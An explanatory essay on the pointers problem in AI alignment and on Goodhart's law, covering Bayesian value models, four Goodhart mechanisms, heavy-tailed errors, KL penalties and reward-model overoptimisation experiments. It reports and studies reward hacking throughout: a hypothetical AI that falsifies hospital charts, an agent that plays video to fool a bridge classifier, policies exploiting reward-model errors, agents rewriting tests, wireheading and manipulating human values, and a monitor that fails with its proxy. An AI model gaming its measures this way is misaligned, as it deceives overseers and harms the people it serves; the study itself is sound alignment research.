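# The pointers problem and Goodhart's law in specifying human values for AI

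## What it means to point an AI at human values

The pointers problem is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people want. People mostly care about things they can't observe directly. For example, a parent wants a child who lives abroad to be happy, but has only phone calls to go on. Anyone who wants an AI to pursue such things has to specify what they correspond to in the world or in the AI's representation of it. A *pointer* is whatever connects a concept in one mind to the thing it refers to, either in the world or in another mind's model. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, began writing about pointers to value in 2017, and John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) gave the problem its best-known statement. A roughly correct pointer would be enough if not for Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy (a measurable or learned stand-in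 for what someone wants) to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises it.

Wentworth starts with an AI that tries to learn what a person wants by showing them snapshots of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world a genocide is quietly under way in an obscure country, and in another it is not. The person would much prefer the second, but they can see only snapshots, not whole worlds. Unless the AI already treats the killings as important enough to show, the two sets of snapshots look about the same and the person ranks them about equally. Occasionally a snapshot does show a mass grave, probably in a news broadcast, since that is how most people hear of such things, and the person ranks that world low. The AI may conclude from all these rankings that the person wants mass killings to stay out of the news.

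Nobody in this story lied, and the AI's conclusion fits the rankings. But each ranking expressed how good a world seemed to the person from the pictures, and the AI mistook that estimate for how good the world actually was. The apparent fix is to tell the AI to optimise the real things the person values instead of the person's estimates. Wentworth spends most of the post showing that this instruction is much harder to state than it looks.

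### A person as a Bayesian agent

A *world-model* is an agent's internal representation of how the world works, which it uses to predict and plan. An *observable* is a variable whose value the agent receives directly, such as a sensor reading. A *latent variable* is one that the agent has to infer, such as another person's happiness. In statistics, a typical first example is intelligence, which researchers can measure only indirectly, through test scores and other proxies. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026), an introduction to Wentworth's later work, applies the term even to a ball in plain view. A toddler receives a stream of visual and tactile data, and her brain constructs the ball to make sense of it. By that standard, nearly everything in a human world-model is latent, including trees, cars, other people and atoms. The observables generally don't determine the values of the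 latent variables. Wentworth notes that even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

A *utility function* scores states of the world by how much an agent values them. An agent that does not know which state it is in uses *expected utility*, the average score of the states it considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. If a letter has a 60% chance of delighting a friend (utility 10) and a 40% chance of leaving the friend indifferent (utility 0), sending it has an expected utility of 6.

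Wentworth's stand-in for a person is the textbook agent built from these parts. Its world-model is a causal graph: a set of variables $X$, with arrows that run from causes to effects and a probability for each variable given its causes. The agent takes in some observables, revises its probabilities by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence), and picks the action $a$ that maximises

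$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,u(X) \mid \text{observations},\ do(a)\,\right]$$

Here $u$ is the utility function and $\mathbb{E}$ is the expectation, which the agent computes from its own world-model. $do(a)$ means that the agent considers what would happen if it caused $a$, rather than what it would infer from learning that $a$ had happened. Wentworth also assumes a clean boundary between the agent and its environment. People have no such boundary, but the assumption avoids other difficulties.

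Most of the inputs to $u$ are latent variables. People generally have preferences about rocks, trees and other people, all of which they infer, rather than about the number of photons that hit their retinas. Because the agent maximises an expectation, it always acts on an estimate of $u$, and nothing in the mathematics requires it ever to learn the true value. For example, someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living a happy life, and never find out. Wentworth's later review of his own post gives a cleaner example, from the line of thought that led him to the problem. In it, people pay to have their names etched on a plaque that will leave the solar system on a spacecraft. They would care a good deal that their names were really on board, even though they might never know if somebody removed the plaque at the last minute. The agent also need not compute $u$ in full.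 It can work out a part of its model only when a question requires it (*lazy evaluation*), so a person's values can extend to people they never think about.

This account should not be taken very literally. According to *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, Wentworth claims only that a Bayesian model often approximates well what capable agents do, whatever mechanism produces their behaviour. He does not claim that a brain contains a tidy causal graph, or that people are optimal maximisers of anything. In *How We Picture Bayesian Agents*, Wentworth and David Lorell (2024) similarly say that their point about latent inputs holds insofar as it makes sense to view real agents as Bayesians.

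In the discussion under the 2020 post, one reader argued that the simplified toy agent makes the problem look harder than it is. In the reader's view, people have no unique set of true values for an AI to find, just as pi has no true rational approximation. 22/7 is easy to remember and 355/113 is more precise, so which is better depends on the use. The reader concluded that designers can only ask an AI to model people sensibly and to satisfy the values in that model. Wentworth answered that if people did have several sets of values, picking one and satisfying it would seem wrong. The reader's objection is fair against the idea of a single correct $u$, but it leaves the rest of the argument mostly intact. Whichever description of a person's values the AI settles on, the inputs to that description will still be things like health and happiness, which the person infers rather than sees.

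### Two intuitions in conflict

The model makes it easier to see what is wrong with the instruction to optimise the real things. Wentworth has two beliefs about the inputs to his values, and both are hard to give up.

A person values the actual state of the world, so an AI that misleads her into thinking things are going well, even unintentionally, has not satisfied her values. But the inputs to her values cannot be complete physical states, because nobody knows the full physical state of the world, and people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. The inputs are high-level things, such as people and illnesses, which are latent variables in her world-model. So $u$ is defined only inside that model, and satisfying her *actual* values would require the true value of a quantity that belongs to an estimator. Wentworth calls this a type error, the programmer's term for applying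 an operation to the wrong kind of data. His example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for her.

In more ordinary cases, the difference between the actual state and the estimate can be measured in numbers. Suppose an overseer must choose between two policies for treating patients, and her utility is the share of patients who recover. Recovery is a latent variable for her because she sees only the charts. She gives 95% credence to a patient's recovery when the chart is marked "recovered" and 5% when it is marked "not recovered". Under policy A, 70% of patients recover and the charts are accurate. Under policy B, 40% recover and every chart is marked "recovered".

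| | Patients cured | Charts marked "recovered" | Overseer's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Policy B | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The rating for A is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.68, very close to the true cure rate. The rating for B is 0.95, more than twice the true rate, so an AI that maximises the overseer's rating will choose B. A policy that marks a fraction $m$ of the charts "recovered" gets a rating of 0.05 + 0.90$m$, a formula that does not include the cure rate. As long as the charts are accurate, $m$ equals the cure rate and the rating rises and falls with it, so the overseer's way of reading charts works well. Under B, $m$ no longer equals the cure rate, and a policy that cured nobody and marked every chart "recovered" would also get 0.95. The overseer's arithmetic is correct, but her world-model does not include B's effect on the charts, and she would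 have ignored them if she had known how B fills them in.

We can easily say what went wrong here because everyone agrees on what it means for a patient to recover, and someone could count the patients who did. Wentworth makes a similar point about the genocide case. Saying that the AI optimised the person's estimate of utility instead of the real utility assumes that there *is* a real utility for the estimate to differ from, so this diagnosis takes a solution to the pointers problem for granted.

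Perhaps the AI should instead describe the actions it could take and have the person rank those, rather than pictures and charts. This would work for the two policies above if she understood what B does. In general, the AI would be maximising the person's expectation of $u$ given the AI's actions, because only her model contains $u$. She would need the processing power to trace the consequences of whatever the AI proposes, and a world-model accurate enough to get them right. The proposal would also have to fit into her model, and Wentworth doubts that even the idea of genetic engineering would have fitted into the world-model of a premodern thinker. People usually judge a world-model by how well it predicts sense data, but hers would have to be judged by how well it estimates the latent variables. It is hard to say what a good estimate would be for a latent variable that corresponds to nothing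 in the world.

### The definition and the dilemma

Wentworth defines the pointers problem with two questions. Which functions of which variables in the environment, or in some other world-model, correspond to the latent variables in an agent's world-model, if any do? And what does "correspond" mean, in terms definite enough to turn into an objective for an AI? He calls this a problem about pointers because, to the agent, its latent variables feel like things out in the world that it can learn about rather than parts of a model, and the problem is to find out what those things are. He thinks the conceptually difficult part is the pointers, not the values.

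Some concepts, such as that of a ghost or a perpetual motion machine, probably correspond to nothing in the world. The concept of a tree, however, picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different world-model could still notice that examining one tree yields information about the next. That predictive power is a fact about the world and doesn't depend on who is looking. Wentworth and Lorell think that most latent variables in most people's models correspond to something in this way, though they treat understanding the correspondence as work still to be done. Until someone has done it, it is unclear what it would mean for an AI to learn human values. Wentworth compares this to an AI that is supposed to learn to imitate grep, a program for searching text, when it has no access to text and no interface that would accept any.

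This leads to a dilemma about which world-model the AI should use. If it uses the human's, it will predict badly, because human world-models contain many errors and leave out even more. If it uses a better one, the variables that the person values may not be defined in it. Better engineering of the AI does not obviously help. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt had already warned that an AI which represents human values as a latent variable in its own model may get them badly wrong if that model is misspecified. Wentworth thinks the situation is worse, because the *inputs* to those values are latent variables in the human's model, which designers cannot choose. At the time, he considered the pointers problem the main conceptual barrier to alignment, except for AI that purely imitates humans, which he thought had mostly unrelated problems.

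Demski, replying in the same discussion, disputed the first half of the dilemma. He argued that an agent should see nothing wrong with an AI that uses the agent's beliefs, since acting on those beliefs maximises expected utility as the agent sees it. If an AI has a person's utility function exactly right but believes that the moon is made of blue cheese, the person has good reason not to trust its plans. If she does trust the AI's model, then another AI that started from her prior (the probabilities she holds before the evidence comes in) would come to trust that model too, so she loses nothing by having it start there. Demski admitted that this sounds like a terrible idea with real people's beliefs. His answer was that the AI should use the prior that people would endorse on reflection, and should also learn from them how they think one ought to proceed when something they value turns out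 not to exist.

That mostly moves the difficulty, since somebody now has to say what people would endorse on reflection. Still, it fits with another reader's criticism, in a review of the post, that a real person is a learner and has no fixed world-model, or at most has one that works as a prior. A utility function for a learner would have to apply to every hypothesis the learner might come to accept, and the reviewer took this as a hint that one can resolve the apparent paradox of values defined in terms of a wrong model. The reviewer could offer only a sketch of how to define such a function.

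Participants in the 2020 discussion also disagreed about how much the problem includes. One imagined talking with an alien until it fully shared the human concept of happiness, though it still did not care whether humans were happy. If this alien posed a pointers problem at all, the participant said, it was a very different one from that posed by a child who believes in ghosts. Wentworth counted both. He replied that a pointer is possible in principle if an AI has some internal structure that matches a human concept, but people still have to know which structure it is, or have some other way of picking it out, before they can build a training signal on it. He defined the pointers problem as specifying what one means well enough that the specification *could* be used to get an AI to do it, and treated getting an AI to follow a specification as a separate problem.

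Understood this way, the pointers problem is close to what researchers call *outer alignment*, the search for a training objective that captures what people want. Wentworth described outer alignment as mostly the pointers problem, and *The pointers problem distilled*, a short restatement of the argument, treats the two as the same problem in different words.

### Stable pointers and the component problems

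Wentworth took the name from Demski. Demski's first post on the subject, in 2017, was about wireheading, in which an AI takes control of the signal meant to measure its success. An AI that tries to maximise the reward it receives has an incentive to seize whatever delivers the reward. Designers can remove that incentive by having the AI score its plans with its current utility function, so that it gains nothing by changing what the scoring system will output later. But if the utility function refers to what some human likes, the easiest way for the AI to get a high score may be to change the human. Demski wanted a way of referring to human values, or a pointer to them, that would give the AI no reason to tamper with them.

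*Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) extends the question to goals in the environment, using the example of teaching an AI to build bridges. One could train a neural network to recognize bridge-building in the AI's camera footage, then use the network's output to direct the AI. The AI could then get a positive classification by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. Its trainers can add that trick to the negative examples, but they cannot foresee every trick, especially if the AI keeps learning while the network stays fixed.

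A better plan is to have the AI first learn a model of the world purely by trying to predict well, and then to train the classifier on the state of that model. This moves the goal from observables to latent variables. The AI should then reject even a trick that nobody foresaw, because no bridge gets built. The plan still has a flaw that more data cannot fix. Because humans labelled the training examples, the hypothesis that "building a bridge" means "being one of the situations that humans labelled as bridge-building in this training set" will always fit the labels at least as well as the intended meaning does. Only an item that the labellers marked both ways could be a counterexample. Demski tentatively suggested having people judge the AI's hypotheses as well, for instance by classifying imaginary worlds in which bridges are built and no labeller exists. The AI would then have to explain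 its learned model in terms that people understand, which he did not claim was easy.

Wentworth was not entirely sure that he and Demski meant the same thing by "pointers". Demski confirmed that they did. He also noticed that readers of Wentworth's post were coming away with different ideas of what the problem was, and so Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separated it into components:

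- *Amplified values.* People cannot evaluate options well enough for anyone to want an AI that simply optimises their evaluations, so somebody has to say what it would mean for them to evaluate better.
- *The compressed pointer.* Nobody can realistically hand an AI the whole of human values, so a small amount of information has to direct it towards learning the rest.
- *Identifiability.* Many different utility functions fit a person's behaviour, and would go on fitting it even with unlimited data.
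- *Ontology mismatch.* Even an exact record of someone's values would use that person's ontology (the set of things and properties that a world-model treats as existing), and an AI with another ontology would not automatically know how to optimise them.
- *Wireheading and human manipulation.* An AI that has to act while it is still uncertain about human values has an incentive to change those values into ones that are easier to satisfy.

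Demski reads Wentworth's post as mainly about ontology mismatch, with some of the first component mixed in. He adds that the whole list assumes a plan to have AI systems learn human values, and that approaches without a model of humans deserve more work than they get. Goodhart's law is item zero on his list. He treats it as a background assumption and the reason the other items matter, because it implies that an approximate value function is almost never good enough to optimise.

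## How optimising a proxy separates it from its target

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody tries to use them for control. People now usually quote a version from the 1990s, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and apply it far outside economics. In a well-known example from 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described how an AI agent trained on a racing video game earned a high score without completing the course.

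Neither wording explains why the regularity collapses, which can happen for more than one reason. Scott Garrabrant, an alignment researcher, proposed four mechanisms in 2017, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave simple models of them. In the basic setup, someone has a goal that gives every state of the world a value, but must use a metric to choose between states. They accept only the states in which the metric exceeds a threshold they have chosen. The four mechanisms often occur together, but they call for different remedies.

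### Four mechanisms

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs because a proxy is a noisy measure of its target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone. The coach will probably get better players than by picking at random, because height helps. But the tallest candidate is probably not the best one, since selecting for height also selects for whatever makes height differ from ability.

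Suppose each option has a value $V$ and an error $\varepsilon$, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and its proxy score is $U = V + \varepsilon$. An option with a score of 4 then has an expected value of only 2. Value and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of any score. When both have mean zero, the general rule is

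$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}\,u$$

which is a simple case of a formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). If the errors had three times the variance of the values, a score of 4 would mean an expected value of 1.

The score is therefore an overestimate, but a higher score still means a higher expected value, so it still makes sense to pick the top scorer. Someone who picks the top scorer from 1,000 options will see a score of about 4.6 and get a value of about 2.3, compared with about 3.2 if they could choose by $V$ directly. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this effect occurs with every inexact metric. It is also the easiest of the four to handle, because anyone who knows the typical size of the errors can correct for them with Bayes' rule.

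*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Sometimes the proxy was a simplification that fitted only ordinary cases. Suppose an answer of $L$ words has quality $L - L^2/1000$, and the people who built the scoring system had seen only answers of up to 100 words. In that range the second term never exceeds 10 points, so scoring answers by length alone looks reasonable. But quality peaks at 500 words and falls back to zero at 1,000, and a system that optimises length will go past both. In other cases the underlying process or the measuring instrument changes. A wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for will seem accurate in mild weather. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal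 Goodhart is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

*Causal* Goodhart comes from intervening. A company may correctly observe that an area is windy and build windmills there, but if it builds enough of them, they slow the wind. The company's own action changed the relationship it was relying on, even though nobody misunderstood anything or had too little data. A more direct example is a teacher who wants students to learn and raises their grades by editing the grade book. An admissions officer who selects students with high grades avoids this particular problem, because choosing a student doesn't change the grades.

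*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second agent with goals of its own. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Another case is the AI in the previous section's hospital example, which marks every chart "recovered".

In a subtler version, nobody offers an incentive. Suppose a regulator selects for high $M = G + X$, where $G$ is the goal and $X$ is irrelevant noise. Another agent, who wants an unrelated quantity $W$ to be high, filters the options first and keeps those for which $W \cdot X$ is large. A large product can come from two high numbers or from two very negative ones, so the filter does not obviously favour high $W$. But selecting for high $M$ tends to select for high $X$, and among the options that remain, those with high $X$ also have high $W$, as the other agent wanted.

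### Heavy-tailed errors

When errors are normally distributed, regressional Goodhart reduces the gains from optimisation but doesn't eliminate them. With other distributions it can eliminate them, depending on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Financial returns are an example, whereas the normal distribution is light-tailed.

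Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, considered an optimiser that accepts only options whose score $V + \varepsilon$ is at least $t$, and asked what happens to the average value of those options as $t$ rises. They proved that

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid V+\varepsilon \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

under the following conditions:

- $V$ and $\varepsilon$ are independent, and $V$ has a finite mean.
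- The error is *subexponential*, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is huge, it is nearly always because one of them is huge.
- The tail of $V$ is lighter than the tail of the error by a sufficient margin: the ratio of the two tail probabilities must shrink faster than $1/t^p$ for some $p > 1$.

Under these conditions, selecting hard enough on the proxy yields an option that is, on average, no better than one picked at random. A very high score can come from a very high value or a very large error, and the error is far more likely. When the error is large enough to clear the threshold on its own, $V$ need not be higher than usual.

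Suppose $V$ is standard normal and the chance that the error exceeds $x$ falls off as $1/x^3$. Options that score above 10 then have an expected value of about 0.3, and those that score above 100 have one of about 0.03. With normal errors, as in the earlier example, the expected values for the same scores would be about 5 and 50, although hardly any options would reach those scores. In the heavy-tailed case, expected value is highest at an intermediate threshold, and under very strong selection it falls back to about what it would be with no selection.

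If the errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, average value instead grows without limit as the threshold rises.

Kwa and colleagues call the bad case "catastrophic", meaning only that the optimiser's work was wasted, which is the worst that can happen in the limit under their assumptions. They assumed independence to study the regressional mechanism, and because other researchers had already formalised cases in which pursuing one goal damages another, according to the discussion of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, an earlier post on the same idea. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law *weak* when over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal, and *strong* when it is harmful. Like Kwa and colleagues, they proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between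 measure and goal.

### The KL penalty

Developers of language models have a standard precaution against all this. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and a *reward model*, a network trained on those comparisons, learns to score outputs as people would. The developers then train the language model, or *policy*, to produce outputs that score well. Because the reward model is only reliable for outputs like those it has seen, they subtract a cost for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, and maximise

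$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $U$ is the reward and $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy produces output $y$. The second term is the *KL penalty*, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. KL divergence is measured in nats, which are like bits but use natural logarithms instead of base 2.

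Kwa and colleagues proved that if the rewards of the starting policy's outputs are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high average reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. To illustrate their construction, suppose that the chance of a reward above $x$ is $1/x^3$ under the starting policy, so that one output in a billion scores above 1,000. Now take a policy that produces such outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward is higher by about 15, and its KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. A policy that produces outputs scoring above a million once in 100,000 tries also gains about 15, but its KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. Raising the threshold further allows the same gain at an even smaller divergence. With a light tail in which the chance of exceeding $x$ is $e^{-x}$, the same two policies would each gain about 10 and have a KL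 divergence of about 10 nats.

If true value is light-tailed, a policy this close to the starting one can't have much higher value, so nearly all the extra reward is error. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a 2024 post on this result, points out that such a policy would also be hard to detect by observing only its actions, because it acts exactly like the starting policy nearly all the time.

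This proves that bad policies exist, but training might not find one. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case value might grow too. They are more pessimistic about a common variant in which developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed level. Suppose a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error in the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are. Once it reaches the KL limit, it can make its exploits more extreme only by making them rarer or by giving worse ordinary answers. When reward is already very high, giving worse ordinary answers lowers reward less than making exploits rarer.

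A bounded reward rules out heavy tails, but it works poorly when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. If developers cap the reward of a stock-trading agent, it will have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Another option is to limit how much the policy may raise the probability of any single action, much as a *quantiliser* does by choosing at random from the top-scoring fraction of options. This limit still gives positive value when errors are heavy-tailed.

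To estimate how heavy the tails are in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one also scored 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the reward distributions looked roughly normal, but the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. The researchers also searched directly for token sequences with very high reward. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in reward, despite a KL divergence of about 13 nats. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, at least in these two models, although the search could not cover all of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences.

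Besides light tails, the reassuring theorems require errors to be independent of value, which Kwa and colleagues admit is probably not the case in practice. In their counterexample, value is standard normal and errors occur only when value lies between −1 and 1. These errors average zero at every level of value and are never heavy-tailed, but they are spread more widely than value itself. The very highest scores therefore come almost entirely from mediocre options with large errors, so selecting harder cannot raise average value above 1. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formalises Goodhart's law without assuming independence.

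### A worked example with three outputs

Dependence between error and value can do more damage than this, even with a bounded reward. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives an example in which a model responds to a prompt with a good answer 49% of the time, a mediocre answer 49% of the time and a "hack" 2% of the time. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature. The hack has a lot of that feature, so its reward is 0.64, higher than the good answer's 0.62 and the mediocre answer's 0.48.

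Before any optimisation, the reward looks like a very good proxy. Its correlation with acceptability is 0.88, because nearly all the model's answers are good or mediocre, and the reward ranks those correctly.

The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty multiplies the starting probability of each output by $\exp(\beta \times \text{reward})$, where $\beta = 1/\lambda$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and therefore stronger optimisation.

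| $\beta$ | Good | Mediocre | Hack | Mean reward | Mean acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 10 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 30 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 100 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 300 | 6% | 0% | 94% | 0.639 | 0.429 |

At first, optimisation mostly moves probability from the mediocre answer to the good one, and acceptability rises. By $\beta = 30$ the mediocre answer has almost no probability left, so the only way to get more reward is to replace good answers with hacks, for a gain of 0.02 each time. Beyond a $\beta$ of about 120, acceptability is lower than it was before training, and in the limit it falls to 0.4.

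Mean reward rises all the way down the table, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady progress. After $\beta = 30$, however, reward rises by only another 0.02 while acceptability halves. This is a small example of extremal Goodhart. Reward correlated well with acceptability across the outputs that the starting model usually produced, but that correlation had almost nothing to do with the output that has the highest reward.

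### Overoptimisation in experiments

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured the same rise and fall in language models in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans to label 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

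They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was *best-of-n sampling*, which means generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell as the proxy score went up. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

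The coefficient $a$ describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and $b$ how quickly it starts to hurt. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = a/(2b)$, and at twice that distance all the gains are gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then found that it still held up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger reward models had smaller values of $b$, so developers could safely optimise harder against them. More training data also helped, once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier along the same curve but did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, although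 Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the shortfall at the start to what Manheim and Garrabrant call regressional Goodhart, and the eventual decline mostly to extremal Goodhart. Simple regressional Goodhart cannot explain a decline, because under the formula above a higher proxy score always means a higher expected value. The researchers did not expect to see adversarial Goodhart, because their models were not capable of it, and they cautioned that the curves might break down for models that were. The gold model stands in for the human judges, so the experiment also can't detect cases in which the judges themselves prefer an answer that only looks right.

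These findings are hard to reconcile with errors that are light-tailed and independent of value, because value should then have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depended on value, meaning that whatever a policy does to get an unusually high error also tends to make its answers worse. They do not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones. Either way, they conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain how well RLHF has worked so far.

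Since 2022, developers have added other kinds of proxy, such as the verdicts of another AI and automatic checks like unit tests for code. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that these all share a weakness with RLHF. Each reduces a complicated objective to a simple score, and so gives the same score to outputs of very different quality. For example, a checker that looks only at the final answer scores a fabricated proof as highly as a valid one if both reach the right answer. (A penalty on what a model writes in its reasoning is also a proxy, since it applies to the text and not to the conduct.) The survey covers behaviour ranging from padding answers to rewriting the tests that are supposed to check the work. An agent that rewrites tests is manipulating the metric, the kind of adversarial behaviour that Gao and colleagues thought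 was beyond their models.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, studied a much simpler failure, in legal reasoning. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions from a legal benchmark. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words. It took no account of whether the answer was right, or whether there was one. The training included a small KL penalty. They then tested the model on 320 new questions from 16 tasks:

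| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct when it did answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The model had mostly stopped giving an answer. Sahoo and Shenk describe this as learning not to commit, and they argue formally that a reward based on surface features makes abstention optimal unless it penalises abstaining. But in many cases the response may have been cut off before it reached the answer. The instructions asked for the answer at the end, and the experiment cut every response off at 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, which is more than would fit, and by the end of training the responses filled the whole allowance. Sahoo and Shenk say that they can't yet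 separate the two explanations, and that testing the trained model with a higher limit would do so.

I also would not read much into the improvement in accuracy among answered questions, because it is based on about 35 answers. On a smaller test set, that accuracy fell to one in five.

Under either explanation, the proxy began diverging from its target early. Accuracy on that smaller set fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while the reward rose.

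Sahoo and Shenk's monitoring score failed along with the reward. It was meant to flag responses that looked lawyerly regardless of their correctness, but it depended almost entirely on length, which training on the reward also increased. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a monitor has to be structurally independent of the proxy it monitors. The study used one model and one random seed, and its reward was far cruder than any a serious developer would use, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

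### Whether there is a target to miss

Demski's warning against optimising approximate values, in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, is too general. If the errors are independent of value and light-tailed, even a crude proxy is good enough, and optimising it harder keeps helping. The warning applies only when errors are heavy-tailed or depend on value. The experiments give some reason to expect that errors depend on value, but they don't show that this is always so.

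Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, makes the more basic objection that calling a proxy "approximate values" assumes people have a single, exact set of values for it to approximate. If they don't, it is unclear what the proxy fails to capture.

Nearly all the work above assumes that a target exists. Manheim and Garrabrant start from a goal defined for every state of the world, Kwa and colleagues start from a variable $V$, and Gao and colleagues use a gold model that is correct by stipulation. The mathematics describes what happens once there is a target, but it can't show that human values supply one.

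Many conclusions still hold because they do not depend on the exact target. In Gans's example, suppose that reasonable people disagree about how acceptable each answer is, rating the good answer anywhere from 0.8 to 1, the mediocre answer from 0.5 to 0.7, and the hack from 0.3 to 0.45. The model at $\beta = 300$ is worse than the model before training on every combination of those ratings, so nobody has to decide which are correct. Similarly, a hospital that cures fewer patients and falsifies its charts has failed under any sensible account of what the overseer wants.

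Goodhart's law can apply between two acceptable accounts of a person's values, when optimising one leads to outcomes that are bad according to the other. For example, a good life could be carefully defined in terms of pleasure or in terms of getting what one wants. The two definitions agree about most ordinary lives, in which people enjoy getting what they want. An AI that optimises the first definition hard enough may leave people with constant pleasure and none of the things they wanted, an outcome that ranks very low on the second. This matters even if neither definition is the real target, because the person would have accepted either one beforehand.

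If there is no fact about $V$, there is no single distance between a proxy and a person's true values that better engineering could shrink to zero, and a figure like the expected value of 2 for a score of 4 has no clear meaning. Goodhart's law also doesn't determine which of the two definitions should take priority when they disagree. The person might have to work that out by thinking about cases they have never considered.

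## Values that a person never fully evaluates

Lazy evaluation, an idea from programming, lets people value the happiness of strangers they never think about. It explains how a small mind can have values about a very large world, and why a person's approval of a large plan can be worth much less than her approval of a small one.

### Lazy world-models and lazy values

A computer can't store an infinite list, but it can store a rule, called a *generator*, for producing one. For the even numbers, the rule is to start at 2 and keep adding 2, which takes one line of code. The program computes items only as they are needed, so if someone asks for the fifth, it works out 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and then stops.

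Wentworth thinks human world-models work in much the same way. A person is part of the world, so a model that listed everything in the world would not fit inside her head. The world-model in *The Pointers Problem* instead resembles a program whose functions can call one another. It might contain one general model of a car and reuse it for every car, with small changes such as a flat tyre. It fills in the details of a particular car only when a question comes up. If a friend asks her whether a bakery in a city she has never visited is likely to be open at noon, she can give a sensible answer, even though she had no opinion about that bakery a moment earlier.

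Values can be lazy too, because a choice requires only a comparison. Suppose a person's utility is a sum over everyone she cares about,

$$u(X) = \sum_i f(X_i)$$

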